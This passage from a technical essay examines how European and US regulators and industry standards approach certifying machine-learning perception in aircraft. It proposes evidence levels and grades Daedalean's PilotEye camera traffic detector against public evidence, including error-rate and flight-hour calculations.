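1. **Requirements.** Engineers start from the system's requirements, such as reporting every intruder by a range of 2 km. From these they derive requirements for the "AI constituent", EASA's term for the learned model and the processing around it, and they write its operational design domain.
2. **Data management.** The team collects, labels and prepares images, divides them into training, validation and test sets, and checks that they are complete and representative.
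3. **Learning management.** Before training starts, the team chooses the type of network, the loss, the training settings and the measures of success.
4. **Training.** The team fits the parameters and uses the validation set to choose between versions.
5. **Learning verification.** The team evaluates the trained model on the test set and examines its stability under small input changes and its robustness in adverse conditions.
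6. **Implementation.** Engineers convert the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft, perhaps storing each parameter with fewer digits.
7. **Verification of the implemented model.** Engineers check that the model still has the required properties on the aircraft's computer, then integrate it with the rest of the system.
8. **Independent verification of data and learning.** Someone outside the development team confirms that the data and the training stayed under control throughout.
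9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers test the complete AI constituent against the requirements they began with.

The W-shaped process improves on DO-178C because it makes the data a product that someone has to verify. It also deals with rounding, since engineers verify the model before and after conversion.

The steps can repeat, although the drawing shows a single pass from left to right. A team whose detector fails learning verification will collect more images, retrain it and return to the same test set, and each reuse weakens the test. One remedy is to withhold part of the test data until requirements verification. A team with 3,000 independent encounters, for example, might use 2,000 for learning verification and withhold 1,000. If the detector missed none of those 1,000 in the final test, the result would still support a claim that its miss rate is at most 0.3%.

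The W also leaves the problem of unlisted conditions from R1 unsolved, because every later check depends on the requirements.

### How much coverage is enough

Two of EASA's objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, are directly relevant to R1 and R2. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) cites them among the objectives that require applicants to show that their data is representative and their verification complete across the operational design domain. EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes, boxes with one dimension for each parameter, and then checking the amount of data and the model's stability in each.

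The method works well with two or three parameters. The eight-parameter example from R1, with four bins per parameter, has 65,536 boxes. Supporting a claim of at most 1% misses in every box would take 300 independent encounters per box, or almost 20 million in total. No developer will collect that many, so the applicant and EASA have to agree on a coarser division. Pairwise coverage would be feasible but would leave most boxes empty.

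The objective is still stronger than anything in DO-178C. An applicant who reports a single recall figure for all weather has not shown that verification covered the domain, and an assessor can cite the objective the applicant has not met.

### Scaling by criticality and AI Level

EASA uses the AI Level and the DAL to adjust the objectives to the application. The AI Level helps determine which objectives apply. For example, a detector that starts a climb while a pilot supervises has to meet objectives about shared authority that do not apply to a simple traffic display. The DAL determines how rigorously the applicant must meet an objective. At the more demanding DALs, someone independent has to confirm the result, while at the least demanding ones the applicant may decide whether to meet some objectives.

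EASA also said in Issue 02 that it did not expect to accept learned models at DAL A or B until it had more experience with them, and it ruled out lowering the DAL of items inside the AI constituent. The runway sign reader in the previous section conflicts with the rule against lowering DALs if its two networks belong to one constituent, because its developers assign DAL D to each network and claim DAL C for the pair. An uncrewed aircraft's only means of seeing traffic would fall outside Issue 02 both because it has AI Level 3 and because its failure could cause a collision.

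Neither adjustment sets a numerical threshold. A stricter DAL adds objectives and requires more independence, but it doesn't set a maximum miss rate. Two suppliers could therefore both meet the robustness objective at DAL C even if one's detector misses 1% of intruders in haze and the other's misses 10%.

EASA also scales its demands on software tools. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA accepts that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A company could use an unqualified network to draw boxes on training images if people checked every box. If they checked only a sample, the company would be relying on the tool and might have to qualify it.

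### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it completes the technical scope of the 2023 roadmap by adding Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, while symbolic AI reasons from explicit rules and facts. Level 3 matters most for perception because it covers uncrewed aircraft that avoid traffic without human help.

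*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an unofficial essay on the opening chapters, describes several further changes, including one to traceability. EASA treats the operational domain and the operational design domain as a "proxy" for tracing a detection to a written rule. The developer shows that the output occurred within the conditions the system was built to handle. This is a weak substitute on its own. If the declared minimum visibility is 5 km and the system misses an intruder when visibility is 6 km, it has failed within its declared conditions. The proxy has little value without the error rates of R2.

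Two new forms of oversight apply to Level 3. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent system replaces the human monitor. Both depend on recognising that the detector has failed, which, as R4 showed, is hardest when it misses an aircraft in clear air.

According to the essay, EASA would also give credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, the applicant could drop one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set floor. If the floor allowed a move from DAL C to DAL D, more than half of the DO-178C objectives would no longer apply.

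There is a good case for this, because a strict rule can delay equipment that would prevent accidents, and a pilot with an imperfect traffic display may be much safer than a pilot with none. But an average benefit can hide a loss in one condition. Suppose pilots without a display miss 30% of intruders in clear air and 60% in haze. With a display that works only in clear air, they miss 5% in clear air but 90% in haze, because they trust the display too much there. If haze occurs in 2% of encounters, the overall miss rate falls from 31% to 7%, even though pilots in haze are considerably less safe. An applicant who claims the benefit should report it separately for each condition, as R2 requires.

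EASA says the introduction of AI cannot lower safety expectations. The proposed credit is compatible with this only if the evidence for the benefit is at least as reliable as the development work it replaces. EASA has not yet published a final Issue 03, so the wording may change.

### The European rule proposal

A concept paper creates no legal duties. EASA is writing formal rules under task RMT.0742, and on 10 November 2025 it published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA notes in its summary that Article 108 of the Act identifies the aviation domains in which EASA's own rules have to reflect those requirements. The Act does not apply them directly to aircraft.

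One of those requirements, set out in Article 15 of the AI Act, is an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article also requires providers to declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but it does not define what is appropriate for a camera in haze. Providers could also declare only an average, so aviation rules would have to require results for each condition.

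The proposal is the first of two and covers AI that assists people or works with them, which corresponds to Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reported that the second, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the regulations for each aviation domain. In its terms of reference for the task, EASA lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic services, and all related certification specifications. Until those changes take effect, a company seeking approval for an airborne camera will still rely on special conditions.

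Progress has been slower than planned. The consultation was due to run for three months, until February 2026, but comments closed in March. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. The agency does not appear to have taken another formal step since.

### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Rules of this kind usually leave the engineering detail to an industry standard. The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns is preparing one, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects authorities to recognise the standard as a means of compliance. That would give it a role similar to that of DO-178C.

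The committee has not yet issued the guidance. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the guidance still listed as a draft on 2 October.

Regulators will need time after publication to accept the standard as a means of compliance. RTCA published DO-178C in December 2011, and the FAA recognised it 19 months later, in July 2013. If the new standard is published in December 2026, the same delay would put recognition in the middle of 2028.

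The title of ED-324 has changed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the draft a "process standard" for products "implementing AI", while the current title refers to "considerations" for systems "implemented with machine learning". DO-178C also has "considerations" in its title, so the new word need not mean a weaker standard. The narrowing from AI to machine learning is more significant. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, which suggests that the first edition will concentrate on models trained from labelled examples, as most detectors are.

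The standard follows the same W-shaped life cycle as EASA. At the top, engineers still use ARP4754 to divide the aircraft's functions among its systems. In the middle, they write requirements for the learned part, manage its data and design the model. At the bottom, they implement the model under DO-178C for software or DO-254 for hardware. A document called the machine-learning model description links the middle to the bottom. It has to define the trained model precisely enough for a different team to reproduce it. Valot and colleagues' work on rounding errors tests whether the reproduction is faithful.

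This division lets an applicant that already develops software under DO-178C keep its processes for the code and add new ones for the data and training. It also means the applicant must complete the hardest evidence, which concerns whether the trained model is good enough, before the DO-178C process starts.

The list of objectives for each assurance level is not final, so applicants cannot yet plan around it, and the committee could still change its robustness requirements. EUROCAE expects to publish supporting information and use cases to help with interpretation in June 2027, six months after the standard. A separate report on information security is due at the end of 2026, so the joint standard, like EASA's concept paper, treats deliberate attack partly as a separate subject.

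### The FAA roadmap

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. It contains principles and a programme of work instead of objectives for applicants, and it specifies no error rates or method for measuring robustness. The FAA intends to stay within existing aviation safety rules where possible, use industry standards, and begin with applications in which a failure would do little harm. Experience from these would inform decisions about more critical uses. Under this approach, a display that helps a pilot look for traffic would come well before a camera that steers an uncrewed aircraft.

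Another FAA principle is to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool, so that responsibility remains with the companies and individuals who build and use it. Describing a traffic detector as a "teammate" could obscure who has to act when it reports nothing.

### The Overarching Properties

The FAA has supported research into a more general basis for approval. An applicant today follows separate standards for systems, software and hardware. The alternative is to show directly that a product has three Overarching Properties, which Michael Holloway of NASA explained in a 2019 report:

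- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what people want from it.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The properties do not mention code, so untraceable parameters are no obstacle in principle. In a 2023 report for the FAA, GE researchers used the properties as the basis for an approach to assuring machine learning.

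To show intent for the traffic detector, the developers must argue that the description "report every intruder by 2 km when visibility is at least 5 km" captures what the aircraft needs. A reviewer who thinks of wildfire smoke can object before anyone collects an image. To show correctness, the developers must then provide evidence that the detector meets the description. Since no detector finds every intruder, they must either write a permitted miss rate into the description or admit that the detector is incorrect.

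Innocuity is the hardest to apply. In conventional software, engineers can find code that no requirement calls for and remove it or show that it is harmless. A network has no such separate parts. Suppose engineers could delete 30% of a detector's parameters without changing its answers on any test image. The description does not seem to require those parameters, but they might determine what the network does under an orange sky. Deleting them would not solve the problem, because the smaller network would still respond in some way to inputs that nobody described.

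Innocuity is more useful when applied to behaviour than to parts. The network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter did something its developers had not asked for, and innocuity depends on whether the aircraft could tolerate that mistake. A backdoor can also cause behaviour the developers had not asked for. Tests can reveal some such behaviour, but nobody can list all of it, so in practice the argument for innocuity will rely heavily on the containment evidence of R4.

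The properties specify what an applicant must show but not how much evidence is enough. This makes them as flexible as a safety case, but it also makes the resulting arguments just as hard to compare.

### Where Europe and the United States differ

EASA and the FAA differ most clearly in how specific their guidance is. EASA gives applicants numbered objectives to work through, while the FAA does not appear to have published an equivalent list for learned models. Numbered objectives help applicants plan, but they may encourage teams to satisfy the wording while missing the purpose. The FAA's approach leaves more room for new kinds of argument, but a small company may spend a lot of money before it learns what the FAA will accept.

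The agencies also classify AI differently. EASA's AI Levels depend on how people and the system share authority, whereas the FAA mainly distinguishes models that continue to learn from those that do not (see R5). If a frozen detector moved from a pilot's display to an uncrewed aircraft, its AI Level would rise from 1 to 3, but its FAA label would stay the same.

EASA's analysis formally includes ethics, partly because of the AI Act, while the FAA roadmap concentrates on safety. This difference should have little effect on the robustness evidence for a camera that detects aircraft. EASA's language of human-AI teaming is harder to reconcile with the FAA's rule against personifying AI, so a supplier may need to describe the same alert function differently to each agency.

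These differences affect how a supplier presents the evidence more than what it must collect. The joint standard should narrow them further if both agencies recognise it. The agencies are also cooperating on approvals more generally. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports regular reviews by their leaders, covering subjects such as certification pathways and flight-deck automation. The agencies have committed to coordinate, but this does not settle how to test a neural network.

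### The levels beside the new guidance

The table below relates the candidate levels to this guidance. Like the earlier crosswalk to DO-178C, it is illustrative.

| Level | EASA objectives | Place in the W-shaped life cycle of EASA and ED-324/ARP6983 | Overarching Property | What still lacks an agreed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Definition of the operational design domain; complete and representative data | Requirements and data management | Intent, then correctness | How finely to divide the domain, and how many independent encounters each part needs |
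| R2 | Performance and generalisation, with verification across the domain | Learning verification, repeated after implementation | Correctness | Sample sizes, confidence levels and error limits for each condition |
| R3 | Stability and robustness of the model | Learning verification, repeated after implementation | Correctness | Which perturbation sets to use, and how to analyse a full-size detector |
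| R4 | Safety assessment and AI safety risk mitigation | Mostly outside the W, at system level | Innocuity, and correctness of the whole system | How to credit a monitor that catches only some misses |
| R5 | Continuing safety assessment and monitoring in operation | After the W | Correctness, if conditions in service change | How much drift should trigger a restriction or withdrawal |

The FAA roadmap has no column because its principles apply to every level and do not set objectives for any of them.

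R1 has the strongest support because EASA names the objectives and suggests a way to meet them. The mathematics for R2 is well established, but the authorities have not settled which figures to require. A committee could add a required confidence level without new research.

EASA asks for evidence of stability, but current tools can prove little about a detector large enough to find distant traffic. An applicant will probably have to rely on tests under small disturbances and explain why a proof is unavailable. Those tests would count towards EASA's objective but would not earn R3.

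For R5, EASA rightly suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. The guidance does not specify how many misses in service should ground the function, and a development standard such as ED-324/ARP6983 is unlikely to do so.

### What a level would add

The main benefit to an applicant would come early. EASA recommends that companies explain the intended function, its limits, the data sources, the validation evidence and the monitoring plans before they discuss a detailed route to approval. An R profile could present most of this on one page. It would also help a supplier that sells one detector to several aircraft makers. Each maker would still do its own safety assessment, but all of them could start from the same error rates and check whether those rates were measured in conditions that match their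 own.

A regulator could use the profiles to compare projects. Suppose five applicants each report that they have met the robustness objective. Their profiles might show that three measured recall separately in haze, one tested only with synthetic fog and one excluded haze altogether. All five reports could be true, but the regulator would know which files to read first.

Applicants already have to distinguish AI Levels from DALs, and another scale would confuse some of them into assuming that R3 corresponds to Level 3. Preparing a profile would also be extra work with no certification credit of its own, so small companies would have reason to object.

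The authorities could get much of the benefit of the levels without adopting them. If the supporting material for ED-324/ARP6983 required a table of misses, independent encounters and confidence limits for each condition, every applicant would publish the core of R2 in the same form. The R label would then be mostly a convenience for R1 and R2, but more useful for R4 and R5, where the evidence comes from several documents and nobody has yet proposed a common format.

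## Grading one system: camera-based traffic detection

Daedalean, a Zürich company founded in 2016, has developed a camera system that detects other aircraft and shows them to the pilot. The aeroplane version, PilotEye, is a joint product with the American avionics maker Avidyne, and the helicopter version is Ailumina Vista. Both are meant to find traffic that transmits no position, such as gliders, drones and birds. The system is a good test of the candidate levels because EASA and Daedalean have published a joint analysis of its risks.

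### From the camera to the cockpit display

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the design as it stood in 2021. A 12-megapixel camera takes an image of 4,290 × 2,800 pixels. Conventional software cuts it into squares 512 pixels wide, at least 54 per image, and a neural network searches each square. For every box it draws, the network gives a probability for each type of aircraft and for "no object". An output of 45% aeroplane, 45% helicopter and 10% no object would mean that something is probably there, but is equally likely to be an aeroplane or a helicopter.

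A tracker, which is also conventional software, then links detections from successive images. The first detection creates only a tentative track, which stays off the display until further detections confirm it. This removes some false alarms but delays the first report. If the network misses a confirmed aircraft for a few frames, the tracker extrapolates its path.

The system is EASA AI Level 1 because the pilot decides what to do with the information. The display may include an enlarged picture of the traffic, which lets the pilot quickly confirm a report. If the network misses an aircraft, the display shows no picture of it. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that a miss may be more critical than a false alarm and is harder to explain.

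### Nearly five years of certification

In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, with EASA validating the work at the same time. This type of certificate approves a modification to existing aircraft. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne is responsible for most of the hardware, and Daedalean for the neural network, the software around it and a programmable chip. The companies seek DAL C. They follow the SAE, DO-178C and DO-254 standards for the conventional parts and the W-shaped process for the network.

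The expected certification date has moved repeatedly. In May 2023, Avidyne's president told Aerospace Testing International that the target was still that year. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gave the end of 2025. Dubois reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that EASA's AI programme manager said the agency's framework made a first Level 1 certification possible in 2025.

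Neither the regulators nor the companies appear to have announced an approval by early October 2026. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 mentions no certified AI system, and AVweb's report on the agency's AI conference that month mentions no certified traffic detector. An approval could have gone unannounced, but the companies would have strong reason to publicise a first one.

The last detailed progress report is from 2025. By June of that year the regulators had completed two of four audits, and AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* gave that summer as the start of the third. The first two audits usually examine plans and development, the third examines verification, and the fourth is a final review. The two completed audits therefore provide little evidence of how often the detector misses an aircraft.

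### How serious a failure would be

Cima and colleagues rate each failure twice, once for a system that advises a pilot and once for an aircraft that flies itself. A "threat" is another aircraft on a collision course.

| Failure | Advising a pilot | No pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Detection stops, with a warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Detection stops, with a warning, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
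| Detection stops, no warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection stops, no warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Misleading information, no warning | Major, or hazardous with a threat | Catastrophic |

The ratings in the middle column are based on the assumption that pilots will look for traffic as carefully as they did before they had the system. But a vendor's listing on SourceHere describes Ailumina Vista as "more attentive and reliable than human vision", and a pilot who believes that will probably look out less. Researchers could test the assumption in a simulator by comparing how soon pilots with and without the system notice traffic that it has missed. The companies do not appear to have published such a test.

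A hazardous failure normally requires DAL B on a large aeroplane. DAL C is easier to justify on the lightest single-engine aeroplanes, where the FAA accepts it even for a primary system whose failure would be catastrophic. But Cima and colleagues also list Class IV, the commuter aeroplanes, which must meet the strictest targets for small aircraft. The public version of their analysis omits the DAL assignment and the fault trees for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check how DAL C would be justified for Class IV.

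### R1: the conditions are public, the coverage is not

Cima and colleagues publish a table of operating limits. The system works in daytime visual conditions, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, at 300 feet or more above the ground. The aircraft may pitch by up to 30° and roll by up to 60° either way. The table is a good start on an operational design domain, but it describes a 2021 concept, and the limits in the certification project may differ. It also omits visibility in kilometres and maximum detection range, the two figures that matter most in haze.

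The only public information about the data is the company's own description. By 2023 Daedalean had about 500 hours of video, with 1.2 million images from 7,000 encounters, according to Aerospace Testing International. At the article's stated rate of six images a second for 10 to 20 seconds per encounter, one camera would produce at most 840,000 images. The rest may come from additional cameras or from outside the encounters.

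A second aircraft acted as the intruder in these encounters, so the number of different intruders may be far smaller than 7,000. People then marked the aircraft they could see in the images, but some may have been too small to see. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that fills a single pixel. Unless the developers also recorded the intruder's position, the training data may label such images as empty sky.

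In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Daedalean's chief executive says the company flies in different regions of Europe and the United States, from deserts to mountains. R1 requires a count of images for each condition and an outside reviewer, and neither is public.

### R2: a sound method without published results

Cima and colleagues propose a generalisation bound, which limits the network's average error on unseen images to the error measured during development plus a margin. They recognise that the tracker also needs errors that average to zero and are uncorrelated from one frame to the next. Combining 20 frames will not correct boxes that are always slightly too wide. Correlated errors occur where the training data were sparse or the task is harder, and they produce long runs of misses. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers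 to study the average error separately in different parts of the operating space. R2 also calls for this, but the public version gives no error rates for any condition.

The published performance figures are detection ranges. PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172 at 2 miles (3.2 km) and a drone of up to 9 kg at "a few hundred yards", according to Aerospace Testing International. These ranges are given without a detection probability, so they could be typical results or the best results in a demonstration.

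The ranges may also differ between cameras. The forward camera covers 60° and each of the two side cameras covers 80°. If all three have the 4,290-pixel sensor of the 2021 design, a Cessna 3.2 km away is 13 pixels wide in the forward view but only 9 in a side view. It would have to come within 2.2 km to be 13 pixels wide in a side view.

An aeroplane flying at 120 knots covers 300 yards in 4.4 seconds. If the tracker took two seconds to confirm the drone, the pilot would have less than two and a half seconds to find it and turn.

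Bad weather reduces these margins further. AOPA reports that the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens but performs worse as visibility falls. An assessor would need to know how much its performance declines.

### What 1,200 flight hours can support

The vendor claims more than 1,200 hours of flight tests in its listing but does not give the number of failures. If there were none, the zero-failure rule puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/1,200, or 2.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is one failure in 400 hours.

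Commuter and large aeroplanes have the same target for catastrophic failures. If their other targets also match, the limits for commuter aeroplanes are 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure and 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one. The bound is 250 times the first limit and 25,000 times the second. It also exceeds 10⁻³, the reference figure for a minor failure.

Even this bound is generous, because the hours count only for the version that flew them and Daedalean was releasing new versions several times a year in 2023. If the final version flew 300 of the 1,200 hours, the bound rises to one failure in 100 hours.

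Developers can't meet the targets through flight testing alone, since the major target by itself would take 300,000 hours. They need other evidence, which differs for each kind of failure. Engineers can calculate how often a camera or computer will break down from the failure rates of its parts, and the DAL process covers errors in conventional code. To estimate how often the network misses traffic, developers need to count encounters rather than flight hours. Daedalean tests hundreds of scenarios, using real and simulated video, but even 500 independent, representative scenarios without a miss wouldn't support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.6%.

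The safety assessment can also account for how rarely a breakdown coincides with a threat. Suppose undetected breakdowns occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour, each lasts an hour, and the aircraft encounters a threat once every 100 hours. A breakdown then coincides with a threat at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets the hazardous target.

This calculation doesn't help with the network's misses, because a miss can happen only when another aircraft is there. If every missed threat counted as a hazardous failure, the network could miss only one threat in 100,000, and showing this would take 300,000 encounters without a miss. The applicant will more plausibly argue that the system is an aid to a pilot who is also looking out, and that an occasional miss is one of its stated limitations. That may well be right for a light aeroplane, but the safety case then depends on the pilot staying alert.

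### R3 to R5

There appears to be no public evidence for R3. A Daedalean engineer describes testing the system "under the worst possible conditions", but a team can test only the conditions it chooses. Cima and colleagues mention isolated errors that might disappear if a single pixel changed, which are the kind a worst-case analysis is meant to find. Each 512×512-pixel colour square contains 786,432 input values, more than five times as many as the largest network in the 2025 verification contest takes, so a proof for the full detector is unlikely soon.

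The public evidence for R4 is more substantial and includes the failure ratings, a health signal that warns the pilot, and several proposed monitors. One monitor measures brightness and contrast in separate parts of the image, because low sun can obscure one corner while the average looks normal. Cima and colleagues also want developers to calculate how often the monitors would miss unfamiliar data. No catch rates or false-alarm rates are public.

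They are stricter about containment than many advocates of runtime assurance. They think the network, tracker and monitors together need a high assurance level, and that a separate system that bounds their behaviour should not lower it. They leave open whether later work could justify some credit for such a system.

R5 depends on experience in service, and PilotEye, which is unapproved, has very little. The helicopter operator Helisul has selected it for its fleet, according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean News*, but no operating results are public. Daedalean keeps the model fixed in flight and tests each update before installation. Its chief executive told Scerri that the company was not yet using data collected by customers. Without such data or other service records, a rise in the miss rate on customers' aircraft could go unnoticed.

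### The grade on public evidence

Strictly, public evidence supports no level, because even R0 requires an accuracy score on test images, and neither the companies nor the regulators appear to have published one. The profile is more informative than the missing grade, since it would show most of the operating limits for R1 and part of the safety analysis for R4. The grade for deliberate attack is H0, because no threat model is public.

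This judgement is based on the published documents, and the detector itself may be very good. The FAA and EASA can inspect the training records, test results, fault trees and tracking algorithm, and their staff have spent several weeks at Daedalean's offices. They might find enough evidence for R2 in daytime visual conditions, and strong evidence of containment. They might also find unpublished failures. Their decision will rest on certification requirements rather than R levels, so they could properly approve a pilot's aid that has no worst-case bound. If they do, outsiders will know that the evidence satisfied both authorities but not what the miss rate is in haze.

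### The same detector on a military drone

The question is practical because the drone maker Destinus has bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) says the civil work will continue, while ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2025) lists defence uses that include navigation without satellites and "seeker technologies for interceptors".

Suppose a military drone uses the detector to avoid other aircraft. Without a pilot, an unannounced loss of detection during a threat becomes catastrophic, and so does misleading information, which could make the drone dive close to the ground. If the detector misses one threat in 100 and the drone meets a threat every 100 hours, the drone fails to avoid a threat 10⁻⁴ times per hour. Adding a radar that independently misses 5% of threats lowers the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶, still 5,000 times the strictest civil target of 10⁻⁹.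 A military authority may set a looser target, but people in the other aircraft would bear part of the risk.

A second sensor is also harder to choose in war. Military Aerospace's *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes drone equipment that receives other aircraft's radio position reports, with radar in a larger version. Military aircraft may stop transmitting these reports, and radar can reveal the drone to an enemy. A camera avoids both problems, but using one increases reliance on the network.

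On a military drone, much of the evidence for R1 would no longer apply. The 2021 design switches off its output below 300 feet, where a drone may need to fly to avoid detection, and its operating conditions exclude night. The developers would have to extend those conditions, collect new data and measure the error rates again. An enemy could also paint an aircraft so that the network fails to detect it, so H0 would no longer be acceptable for a function that prevents collisions.

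Daedalean's *The Vision of the Future AI-Enhanced Cockpit* says that the company expects to develop its systems up to DAL A for full autonomy, and that moving from DAL C to DAL A adds verification steps but leaves implementation steps unchanged. This is reasonable for conventional code, but verification is the difficult part for the network, and EASA did not anticipate accepting learned models at DAL A or B in its 2024 guidance.

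An interceptor's seeker would need a separate grade because it has to steer towards the right aircraft, whereas a traffic detector helps a pilot avoid all of them. A false alarm from a traffic detector may cause a needless turn, but one from a seeker could make the interceptor attack the wrong target. Daedalean's chief executive calls uncertified military markets "excellent proving grounds" for the civil products. Military use can expose faults and supply images, but hours flown on a drone count towards PilotEye's error rates only if the model, camera and conditions are the same.
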